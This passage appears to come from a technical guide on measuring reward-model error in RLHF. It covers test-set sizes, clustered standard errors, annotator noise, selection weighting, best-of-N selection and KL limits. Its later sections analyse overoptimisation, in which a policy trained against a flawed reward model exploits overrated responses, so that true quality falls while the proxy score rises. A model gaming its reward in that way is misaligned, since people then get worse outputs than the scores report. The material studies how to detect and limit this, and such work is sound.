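Every comparison kept for testing is one fewer for training. In the summarisation study, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. If the same trend holds for a developer with 10,000 labels, the trade-off looks like this:

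| Comparisons held out | Accuracy lost by training on the rest | Margin of error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 points | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.3–0.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | ±1.3 points |

Holding out 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons is a good tradeoff here. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 lowers accuracy by another 0.7 points and narrows the margin of error by about the same amount, so it makes sense only if a decision depends on that precision. With 100,000 labels, holding out 5,000 would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

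Training and test labels can also come from different sources. Cheap labels from an AI model may be good enough for training, but held-out error measures agreement with whoever labelled the test set, so a developer who cares about human preferences should use human labels for the test set first. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round of development. That set could later become training data.

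When a developer has only a few hundred labels, cross-validation uses them more efficiently than a single held-out set. In tenfold cross-validation, the developer divides the comparisons into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test set. With 500 labels, each model trains on 450, and all 500 contribute to the error estimate.

This takes ten training runs, which is trivial for a linear layer on frozen features but takes a lot of compute for a network with billions of parameters. The result is an average over those ten models. The model the developer will use is usually trained on all 500 comparisons and may be slightly better, but it is untested. The ten results aren't independent, because any two of the training sets share most of their comparisons, so an interval that treats the 500 outcomes as independent can be too narrow.

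Cross-validation doesn't remove the bias from choosing the best of many models, and Dwork and colleagues note that it wouldn't have prevented the false 63% in their experiment. Nested cross-validation deals with this bias by repeating the whole selection process inside each outer training portion and using the outer test part only to score the winner. With ten outer parts, ten inner parts and 20 candidate settings, selection takes 2,000 training runs, and training the ten winners takes another ten.

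## Repeated prompts, shared annotators and noisy labels: where the i.i.d. assumption fails

Measuring a reward model's error to within five percentage points takes 738 comparisons if they are independent, but preference labels rarely are. If annotators rank nine responses to each prompt, the same precision can take 5,904 comparisons. Labelling mistakes raise the number further, by a factor of two to four at the agreement rates laboratories report. If developers picked pairs because the model was unsure about them, they can't use those pairs to measure its average error unless they know how likely they were to pick each one.

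### Where the dependence comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking of K responses gave K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step prevented the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data.

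Conversations create larger groups of related pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two datasets in which people judge responses while chatting with language models. In PRISM, 1,400 people produced 57,900 pairs over 8,000 conversations. In the English part of Community Alignment, 770 people produced 137,000 pairs, about three for each turn of a conversation. Each turn offers four responses, so at least two of any three pairs from the same turn must share a response.

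Some developers reuse text on purpose. In the branching datasets of Qiu and colleagues, several responses share an opening, so a judgement about one is also evidence about the others. This helps training, but a test set built this way contains less evidence than one with the same number of independent pairs.

Annotators are another source of dependence, because one person's labels share that person's tastes and habits.

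| Dataset | Judgements or pairs | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | at least 121,000 | over 6,400 | about 19 |
| PRISM | 57,900 | 1,400 | 41 |
| Community Alignment (English part) | 137,000 | 770 | 178 |
| MultiPref | 41,844 | 227 | 184 |

The average number of labels per annotator can hide how much a few people contribute. In *WebGPT* (2021), five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), about 20 crowdworkers provided roughly 80% of the data.

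Labelling rules can change during a project. InstructGPT's developers revised their instructions over time, and they told labellers to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Labels can also differ between vendors. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one company mostly gave clear verdicts while those from another hedged more often, although easier prompts might also explain this. An error rate averaged over two sets of rules may not match the rate under either. To check whether a rule change affected the labels, a developer can have annotators relabel a few hundred early pairs under the new rules, then compare the share of labels that change with the share that change when the rules stay the same.

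Collection also tends to run in rounds. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which vendors deliver weekly batches and teams discard more of the early ones. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers prefer to compare responses from their latest model, so the pairs in each round depend on the labels from earlier rounds.

A new round may also bring in new people. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from the less educated users in Community Alignment, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

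### Effective sample size

Suppose a test set consists of clusters, such as prompts, with c comparisons each. Score each comparison 1 if the reward model orders it correctly and 0 if not. Let v be the variance of one such outcome and ρ the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of c variances and c(c − 1) covariances:

cv + c(c − 1)ρv = cv · (1 + (c − 1)ρ).

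If the outcomes were independent, the variance would be cv, so clustering multiplies it by 1 + (c − 1)ρ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, traces this factor to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For 36 pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 35 × 0.2 = 8, so it takes 5,904 comparisons from 164 prompts to match 738 independent ones. The 36 pairs from each prompt carry as much information as 4.5 independent pairs, and adding more pairs from the same prompt could not raise that above 1/ρ = 5.

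The developer could instead collect one pair for each of 738 prompts. At ρ = 0.2, annotators read 1,476 responses under either design. Rankings require less reading than separate pairs if ρ is lower, and more if it is higher.

Published values of ρ for reward models are hard to find, but language-model benchmarks show how large it can be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. That is a design effect of 3.5, or a ρ of about 0.28. Allowing for clusters raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage, and tripled it on DROP, which has about 16.

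Even a tiny correlation among an annotator's labels matters, because each annotator labels many pairs. If 20 people label 200 pairs each and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is about 5, so the 4,000 labels carry about as much information as 800 independent ones.

Whether annotators should count as clusters depends on whose preferences the developer wants to predict. If the same 20 people will make all future judgements, their shared tastes are part of the population, but if they stand in for a wider public, they are a sample of 20. InstructGPT's developers tested how well their reward models predicted new labelers' preferences by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for new labelers, against 72.4% for those who had supplied training data. More labels from the original group would have made the 72.4% estimate more precise but would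 not have revealed the drop. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit quirks in how they label.

### Computing a clustered standard error

A developer can calculate a margin of error without knowing ρ in advance. For each cluster, the developer multiplies the cluster's size by the overall accuracy to get the expected number of correct answers, then squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers. The margin of error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of comparisons. Miller's formula is the same apart from a negligible correction.

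Suppose a test has 200 prompts with five pairs each, and the model orders 700 of the 1,000 pairs correctly. It then orders an average of 3.5 pairs per prompt correctly.

| Correct out of 5 | Prompts | Difference from 3.5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 1.5 | 180 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 20 | −2.5 | 125 |
| 0 | 20 | −3.5 | 245 |

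The squares add up to 590, so the standard error is √590 / 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent would give 1.4 points. The 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 360 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.45.

The same calculation can compare two reward models if each pair is scored 1 when only model A is right, −1 when only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a single statistical model with separate terms for questions and clusters. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that computes clustered standard errors.

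When labels that share a prompt are correlated, and so are labels that share an annotator, a common approach is to add the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by annotator, then subtract the variance clustered by prompt-annotator pair. The subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice.

*GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for all these formulas, because with fewer the standard errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. A developer with 20 annotators would therefore gain more from recruiting another 30 than from collecting more labels from the first 20.

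### Splitting by prompt and annotator

If developers split pairs at random, pairs from the same prompt can end up in both the training and the test set. *ResponseRank* splits MultiPref this way, keeping 2,000 of 9,846 pairs for testing. The full dataset has nearly two pairs per prompt. If every prompt had exactly two, about 80% of the test pairs would share a prompt with a training pair. Comparisons between training methods may still be fair, because every method gets the same advantage, but the measured accuracy may overstate how accurate the reward model is on new prompts.

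It is safer to group all pairs that have the same or nearly the same prompt, or that share a response, and to put each group entirely in either the training or the validation set. InstructGPT's developers removed prompts with long shared openings, accepted at most 200 from any one customer, and put each customer's prompts entirely in one set. The 14,399 customer prompts in their validation set still came from only about 500 customers, an average of 28 each.

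Splitting by annotator works the same way. Verhoeven and colleagues keep each user on one side of the split, and so does *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people judged responses to their own questions. The people in these datasets also supplied the prompts, so a single split separates both annotators and prompts.

When many annotators label the same pool of prompts, a developer can set aside 20% of the prompts and 20% of the annotators for testing. If every annotator's labels are spread evenly over the prompts, 64% of the labels remain for training. Another 16% pair new prompts with familiar annotators, 16% pair familiar prompts with new annotators, and 4% pair new prompts with new annotators. With 40,000 labels, the last group has 1,600. The developer can then compare the error in the three test groups to see whether new prompts or new annotators raise it more.

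Even this split leaves some shortcuts in place. In PRISM, which language model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of what Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models memorised. A reward model that just favours one language model's style can look accurate when the same 21 language models supply both the training and test responses. Testing on responses from language models left out of training would expose this.

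### Responses that appear in many pairs

Grouping the pairs into clusters doesn't help when any two responses in a large pool can form a pair. This happens, for example, when people score each response separately and developers build pairs from the scores. A pool of n independently drawn responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and statisticians call an average over all of them a U-statistic.

Wassily Hoeffding handled these averages by shuffling the n responses, then pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. The n/2 pairs have no response in common, so they are independent. Averaging the results over all possible shuffles gives exactly the average over all pairs. The exponential function in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is convex, so this averaging can't make the bound worse. The inequality therefore holds with n/2 in place of the number of comparisons.

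This formula requires 1,476 responses for a margin of five points, even though they form over a million pairs. The actual precision may be better, but extra pairs from the same responses can't reduce the uncertainty from sampling so few responses.

Two error bounds for trained networks also shrink at a rate set by the number of items, not the number of pairs. Zhou and colleagues prove one for networks that predict the difference between two items' labels. *Generalization analysis with deep ReLU networks for metric and similarity learning* (Zhou, Wang and Zhou, 2024) proves the other for networks that judge whether two items belong to the same class.

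### Guarantees that survive dependence

If clusters are independent and equally large, the standard theorem still holds with the number of clusters in place of n. Taking one random pair from each prompt gives an i.i.d. sample, so a dataset with 36 pairs per prompt splits into 36 such samples. The gap between training and population error on the whole dataset is at most the average of the gaps on these samples. The requirement of 8,000 comparisons per unit of pseudo-dimension therefore becomes 8,000 prompts per unit. InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts yielded at least 199,000 pairs, but these count as at most 33,207 examples.

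The same argument extends Hoeffding's inequality to clustered test sets, but it then requires 738 prompts instead of 164, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which a model gets all the pairs from a prompt right or all of them wrong. The figure of 164 assumes that ρ is 0.2 and comes from a variance calculation that isn't a strict guarantee. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives a guarantee with 214 prompts if ρ is at most 0.2.

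Other kinds of dependence fade with time, as when an annotator's tiredness affects a run of neighbouring labels. Theorists deal with this by cutting the sequence into blocks and using every second one. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, but with blocks of 50 labels, 40,000 labels give only 400 usable blocks. The failure probability also rises by an amount that depends on how fast the dependence fades, and a developer would have to assume that rate. An annotator's lasting tastes don't fade, so theorists handle them by grouping labels into clusters by annotator instead.

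When comparisons are collected in rounds, each new one can depend on everything before it, so the analysis needs a martingale argument. For a reward model fixed before collection starts, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same sample size as for independent data, 738 comparisons. However, it guarantees only that the measured error is close to the average error over the rounds in the test set. If the model misorders 20% of pairs in the early rounds and 35% in the later ones, a test set drawn equally from both gives an error of about 27.5%, which may be far from the error in the next round. Developers should therefore report the error on the newest round separately.

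Training error is harder to certify with such data. Guarantees based on counting 16-bit settings or description lengths keep the same constants, because the union bound also works with Azuma–Hoeffding. The standard theorem doesn't carry over in general, because its proof swaps comparisons between two samples, which is valid only if their order doesn't matter. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari showed that for a guarantee to hold however the next comparison is chosen, a stricter kind of dimension must be finite. That dimension is infinite even for linear reward models with two features.

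### Random labelling errors

Noise is a separate problem, because perfectly independent labels can still be wrong. Suppose every label has the same probability q of pointing the wrong way. A reward model with true accuracy a agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + a(1 − 2q).

With q = 0.25, a true accuracy of 90% is observed as 70%, and each point of true accuracy changes the observed accuracy by only half a point. Measuring the true accuracy to within five points therefore requires measuring the observed accuracy to within 2.5 points, which takes 2,952 comparisons instead of 738. For training, the standard theorem requires about 37,000 examples per unit of dimension instead of 8,000.

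The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate of q. If the observed accuracy is 70%, q = 0.22 would imply a true accuracy of 86%, and q = 0.28 would imply 95%.

Developers can estimate q from how often annotators agree. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at rate q, they agree with probability A = 1 − 2q(1 − q). Then (1 − 2q)² = 2A − 1, so noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(2A − 1).

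| Source | Who agreed | Agreement | Implied q | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Labelers with each other | 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72.6% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72% | 17% | 2.3 times |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people three days later | 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
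| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |

By this reasoning, InstructGPT's reward model, which matched 72.4% of its labelers' choices, had a true accuracy of about 83%.

The retest figure comes from only ten people and 75 repeated pairs, so its margin of error is at least ten points. It also counts a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement. Still, it suggests that people often don't repeat their own choices. The ten people repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better", but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better".

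So q varies between pairs. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing them. Averaging over such different pairs makes the correction unreliable, particularly if the reward model also makes more errors on the hard pairs.

Asking several people about each pair reduces random errors. If q is 17%, a majority of three is wrong about 8% of the time. That should have raised the summarisation labelers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 78%, and the actual figure was 77%. If all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, a majority vote would not have helped. But the result doesn't show whether those in the minority made mistakes or had different tastes.

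### Disagreement that is not error

Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Nobody makes a mistake, yet two random users agree only 52% of the time. The noise formula would treat this disagreement as noise with q = 0.4. A reward model that always favours the short answer matches 60% of the labels, and the formula would "correct" this to 100%, even though the model is wrong for 40% of users.

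Labels from people with different values are also not independent across pairs. Someone who likes long answers will differ from the majority in the same direction on hundreds of pairs. More labels from that person don't cancel the difference, and a majority vote removes it from the data.

Much real disagreement seems to be of this kind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs on which annotators chose different responses, excluding those with only ties or slight preferences. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The researchers read samples of them to identify the causes of disagreement, often finding more than one per pair. Length contributed in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, an ambiguous task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. These shares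 are approximate because the researchers sometimes disagreed about the causes.

They also found that ordinary reward models predict about as strong a preference on pairs where annotators disagree as on pairs where annotators agree. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made the predictions less extreme but didn't separate the two kinds of pair. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each response separated them better. When testing a reward model, a developer can report accuracy separately for pairs with near-unanimous labels and pairs with divided labels, and for different groups of annotators.

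Published agreement figures often understate this disagreement. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 using all the annotations. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but this figure covers only the three most similar ratings of each pair. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar filtering raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.791.

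Filtering labels by agreement can produce high agreement even when the labels are random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them must choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar answers would give perfect agreement. Filtering may still remove careless work, but a kappa calculated afterwards can't be used to estimate q for new labels.

### Pairs chosen for labelling

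Developers often pick the pairs they expect the model to learn most from, such as those whose two responses it scores nearly equally. For example, the last 5,000 training pairs in *RightDiff* were ones the model got right only some of the time. A model's error on such pairs will usually overestimate its population error.

Selecting which pairs to test on can also raise a model's measured accuracy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model chose 15 of each person's 100 candidate pairs, favouring those in which personal information substantially changed the response. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, because people were very inconsistent on the others. Its accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies to clear preferences among the selected pairs, not to everything those people might ask.

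The simplest remedy is to label a separate random sample and use it only for testing. The alternative is to record the probability of selecting each pair and weight its result by the inverse of that probability.

Suppose a reward model is unsure about 10,000 of the 100,000 pairs in a pool. It misorders 45% of those and 15% of the rest, so its population error is 18%. A developer labels 2,000 of the unsure pairs and 500 of the others, chosen at random within each group. The raw error on this sample averages 39%. Weighting each labeled pair by the number of pool pairs it represents, 5 for an unsure pair and 180 for any other, brings the average to 18%.

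The weighted sample has a wider margin of error, ±2.8 points compared with ±1.5 for 2,500 pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. It is as informative as about 710 random pairs, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 labels that represent 90% of the pool.

Weighting fails completely if some pairs had no chance of selection. A developer who labels only the 2,500 most uncertain pairs learns nothing directly about the other 97,500. Including even a few hundred random pairs in every round avoids this problem.

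## Held-out error after a policy is optimised against the reward model

Optimising against a reward model makes the responses it overrates more common. If 1% of responses wrongly score above all the others, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses yields one of them about 15% of the time, and picking from 256 yields one about 92% of the time. To detect this, a developer has to label responses from the optimised policy. If people check 300 of them and find no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

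### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose a share p of the policy's responses are bad but score higher than all the others. Picking the highest-scoring of N independent samples then selects one of these bad responses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

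| Candidates | Bad picks if p = 1% | Bad picks if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% |

An ordinary held-out test can miss this flaw. With p = 1%, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one bad response. If the reward model misorders all of those pairs and 25% of the rest, its held-out error is 26.5%, compared with 25% for a model without the flaw. A test set of 2,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about two points, so it couldn't reliably tell the two models apart, even though best-of-256 sampling with the flawed model would nearly always pick a bad response.

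The damage depends on where the overrated responses fall in the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues show that, when no two responses tie, best-of-N picks a response y with probability F^N − G^N, where F is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than y and G is the share that score strictly lower. They derive this for selection by true reward, but the algebra is the same for any score. If the overrated 1% sit between the 94th and 95th percentiles instead of at the top, they make up 0.95^16 − 0.94^16, or 6.9%, of best-of-16 picks and only about two in a million best-of-256 picks. The held-out error would be nearly the same as when they were at the top.

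### From the old distribution to the new one

Extending a held-out guarantee to an optimised policy requires a limit on how much more often that policy writes any given response. Let C be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the starting policy. Take comparisons between one response from the policy under test and one from the starting policy. Any kind of error is then at most C times as frequent after optimisation:

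error with the optimised policy ≤ C × error with the starting policy.

If both responses come from the optimised policy, the factor is C².

For best-of-N, C is at most N, because the selected response is one of N draws from the starting policy. A 1% error can therefore grow to at most 16% at best-of-16, close to the exact worst case of 14.9%. At best-of-256 the bound is 256%, which is vacuous. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that several earlier analyses of best-of-N relate reward to distance from the starting policy but give no guarantee about true quality when the reward model is wrong.

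The bound is useless for a reward model's overall error rate, because a 25% error rate multiplied by four is 100%. It can be useful only for rare errors, such as preferring a response that people find clearly worse. Even then, it multiplies the measurement uncertainty by C. To keep that uncertainty within five percentage points at best-of-16, a developer has to measure the original error to within 0.31 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 189,000 held-out comparisons instead of 738. For training error, the standard theorem's requirement rises from 8,000 to about 3.3 million comparisons per unit of dimension.

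Reinforcement learning can make C far larger, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a response. If each of a response's 500 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times as likely.

Developers usually track the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one instead of this maximum. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the optimised policy's responses. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 4.5 at N = 256. Under a limit of 1.8 nats, an optimiser that favoured only the bad 1% of responses could still raise their share to about 55%. A limit of 0.1 nats would hold them to about 8%.

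Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the optimised policy earns nearly as much true reward as the best possible one. But they also proved that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. This can happen because a response that the reward model overrates may be so rare in the data that it adds almost nothing to the error.

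A policy optimised against a reward model can still favour bad responses when training penalises distance from the starting policy. A penalty of β times the KL divergence leads to a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If a bad response has an original probability of one in 1,000 and scores 10β above all the others, its new probability is 96%.

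### Gains that rise and then fall

In the classic 2022 measurements, Gao and colleagues optimised policies against smaller reward models trained on labels from a large "gold" reward model, the same one that stood in for people in their learning-curve experiments. They then scored the results with the gold model. Its score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect researchers call overoptimisation.

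With d as the square root of the KL divergence, simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best result came at N = 20, for example, the gain would be gone by about N = 10,000.

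Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall on their own. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 3 points above average then has an expected true reward 1.5 points above average. Optimisation therefore raises the expected true reward by half as much as the score, and never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

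More training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

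where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, and with an imperfect reward model it risks a decline.

For the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, that point is 11.3 nats if p is 1, and 4.4 nats if p is 0.001. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop, but it does suggest how the stopping point should move with the number of labels. Doubling the labels adds about 0.7 nats, roughly the same as doubling the number of candidates, N, in best-of-N, so the number of labels has to grow about as fast as N. Aouad and colleagues' experiments support the dependence on M, but they used machine labels and didn't train a policy.

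A policy can get worse while its logged KL divergence appears very small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model learned legal reasoning from an imperfect reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats. If the log measured divergence over whole responses, the accuracy of sampled answers could have changed by at most about eight points. The logged value is therefore probably an average per token, although the small sample may also have exaggerated the fall. Over a 500-token response, 0.007 nats per token adds up to 3.5 nats. Developers who set a KL limit need to know whether their software reports divergence per token or per response.

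### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

A reward model may be much less accurate on a policy's responses even before the policy is optimised against it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs written by their 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A strong reward model supplied the labels. They made another reward model by compressing the true scores, which kept every pair in the right order but left little difference between the scores of the policy's typical responses. The table shows three of the five and the compressed one.

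| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Compressed true scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The model trained only on UltraFeedback lost 17.5 points of accuracy when tested on the policy's own responses. Some of that loss was unavoidable because responses from a single policy are similar and hard to rank, but training on the policy's pairs raised accuracy on them by seven points.

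When Razin and colleagues trained the policy against each reward model, the perfectly accurate model improved it much more slowly than several less accurate ones. Policy-gradient training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, by an amount that depends on the difference. If all the likely responses score about the same, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time.

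After one epoch of training, the true improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures come from a few reward models, one deliberately odd, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer runs, inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could make the policy worse.

Larger comparisons also find that accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each. They tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a misordered pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average, because training wouldn't promote that response. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement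 stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same family and the training prompts were similar. When the two started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring model.

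Better tests may narrow the gap. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates generative reward models on whether their reasons are sound as well as whether they choose the right response. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while accuracy alone was a weak predictor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores track policy quality much better than other benchmarks do. The tests' own developers produced both results, and anyone using a different policy would need to check that they still hold.

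### When held-out accuracy is a good guide

Held-out accuracy predicts results well when optimisation is mild. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand best-of-1,000 selection equally well, regardless of their size and number of training labels. In that setting, a developer could compare reward models by held-out loss, but the loss wouldn't show how far to optimise.

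Short training also limits the harm from reward errors on responses the starting policy almost never produces. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with one prompt. With feature vectors of length at most 1 and reward errors as large as the scale allows, the errors change the final policy by at most five percentage points after one unit of training time if the affected responses start with a total probability of about two in a million. For each further unit of training time, that starting probability must be about 22,000 times smaller for the same limit to hold. The guarantee therefore soon stops being useful as training continues, although the proof may overstate how quickly.

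A strong enough KL penalty also limits how much the error can grow. If all scores lie within a range B, a penalty of β times the KL divergence keeps C, the largest factor by which any response becomes more likely, below e^(B/β). With β equal to B, that factor is at most about 2.7, so a 0.1% error can grow to at most about 0.27%. Penalties in practice are usually much weaker. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05, which would give a limit of e^200 for scores with a range of 10.

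Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for linear rewards relies on lowering the scores of poorly covered responses. It also applies to the optimised policy if the comparisons cover the responses a good policy would give, a condition closely related to connectivity. Aouad and colleagues' model gives a reason for this kind of caution. If each score equalled the response's average true reward given the labels, the optimised policy's average score would equal its average true reward. A response the labels gave no information about would get an average score, so the policy wouldn't favour it because of a chance overestimate.

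### Fresh labels, limits and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to collect human comparisons of the optimised policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to make the comparisons. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence, but some overoptimisation remained.

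Training on the labels from all rounds together worked best. This gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so the improvement reflects both fresh labels and a larger dataset. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels still did much better than the first-round model, so fresh labels helped even when the number of labels stayed the same.

Wolf and colleagues found that improvements shrank after the third round. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a similar pattern under simplifying assumptions. Splitting the same distance into k rounds adds bd · ln k to the gain, so the second round adds 0.69bd and the fourth adds 0.29bd. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original version each round, because policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

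Limiting optimisation needs no new training labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true score at a given KL distance from the starting policy. A developer can therefore save several checkpoints and ask people to compare each one's responses with those of the starting policy. With five checkpoints, measuring all five win rates to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1,060 comparisons per checkpoint, or 5,300 in total. If the win rate starts to fall while the reward model's score is still rising, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

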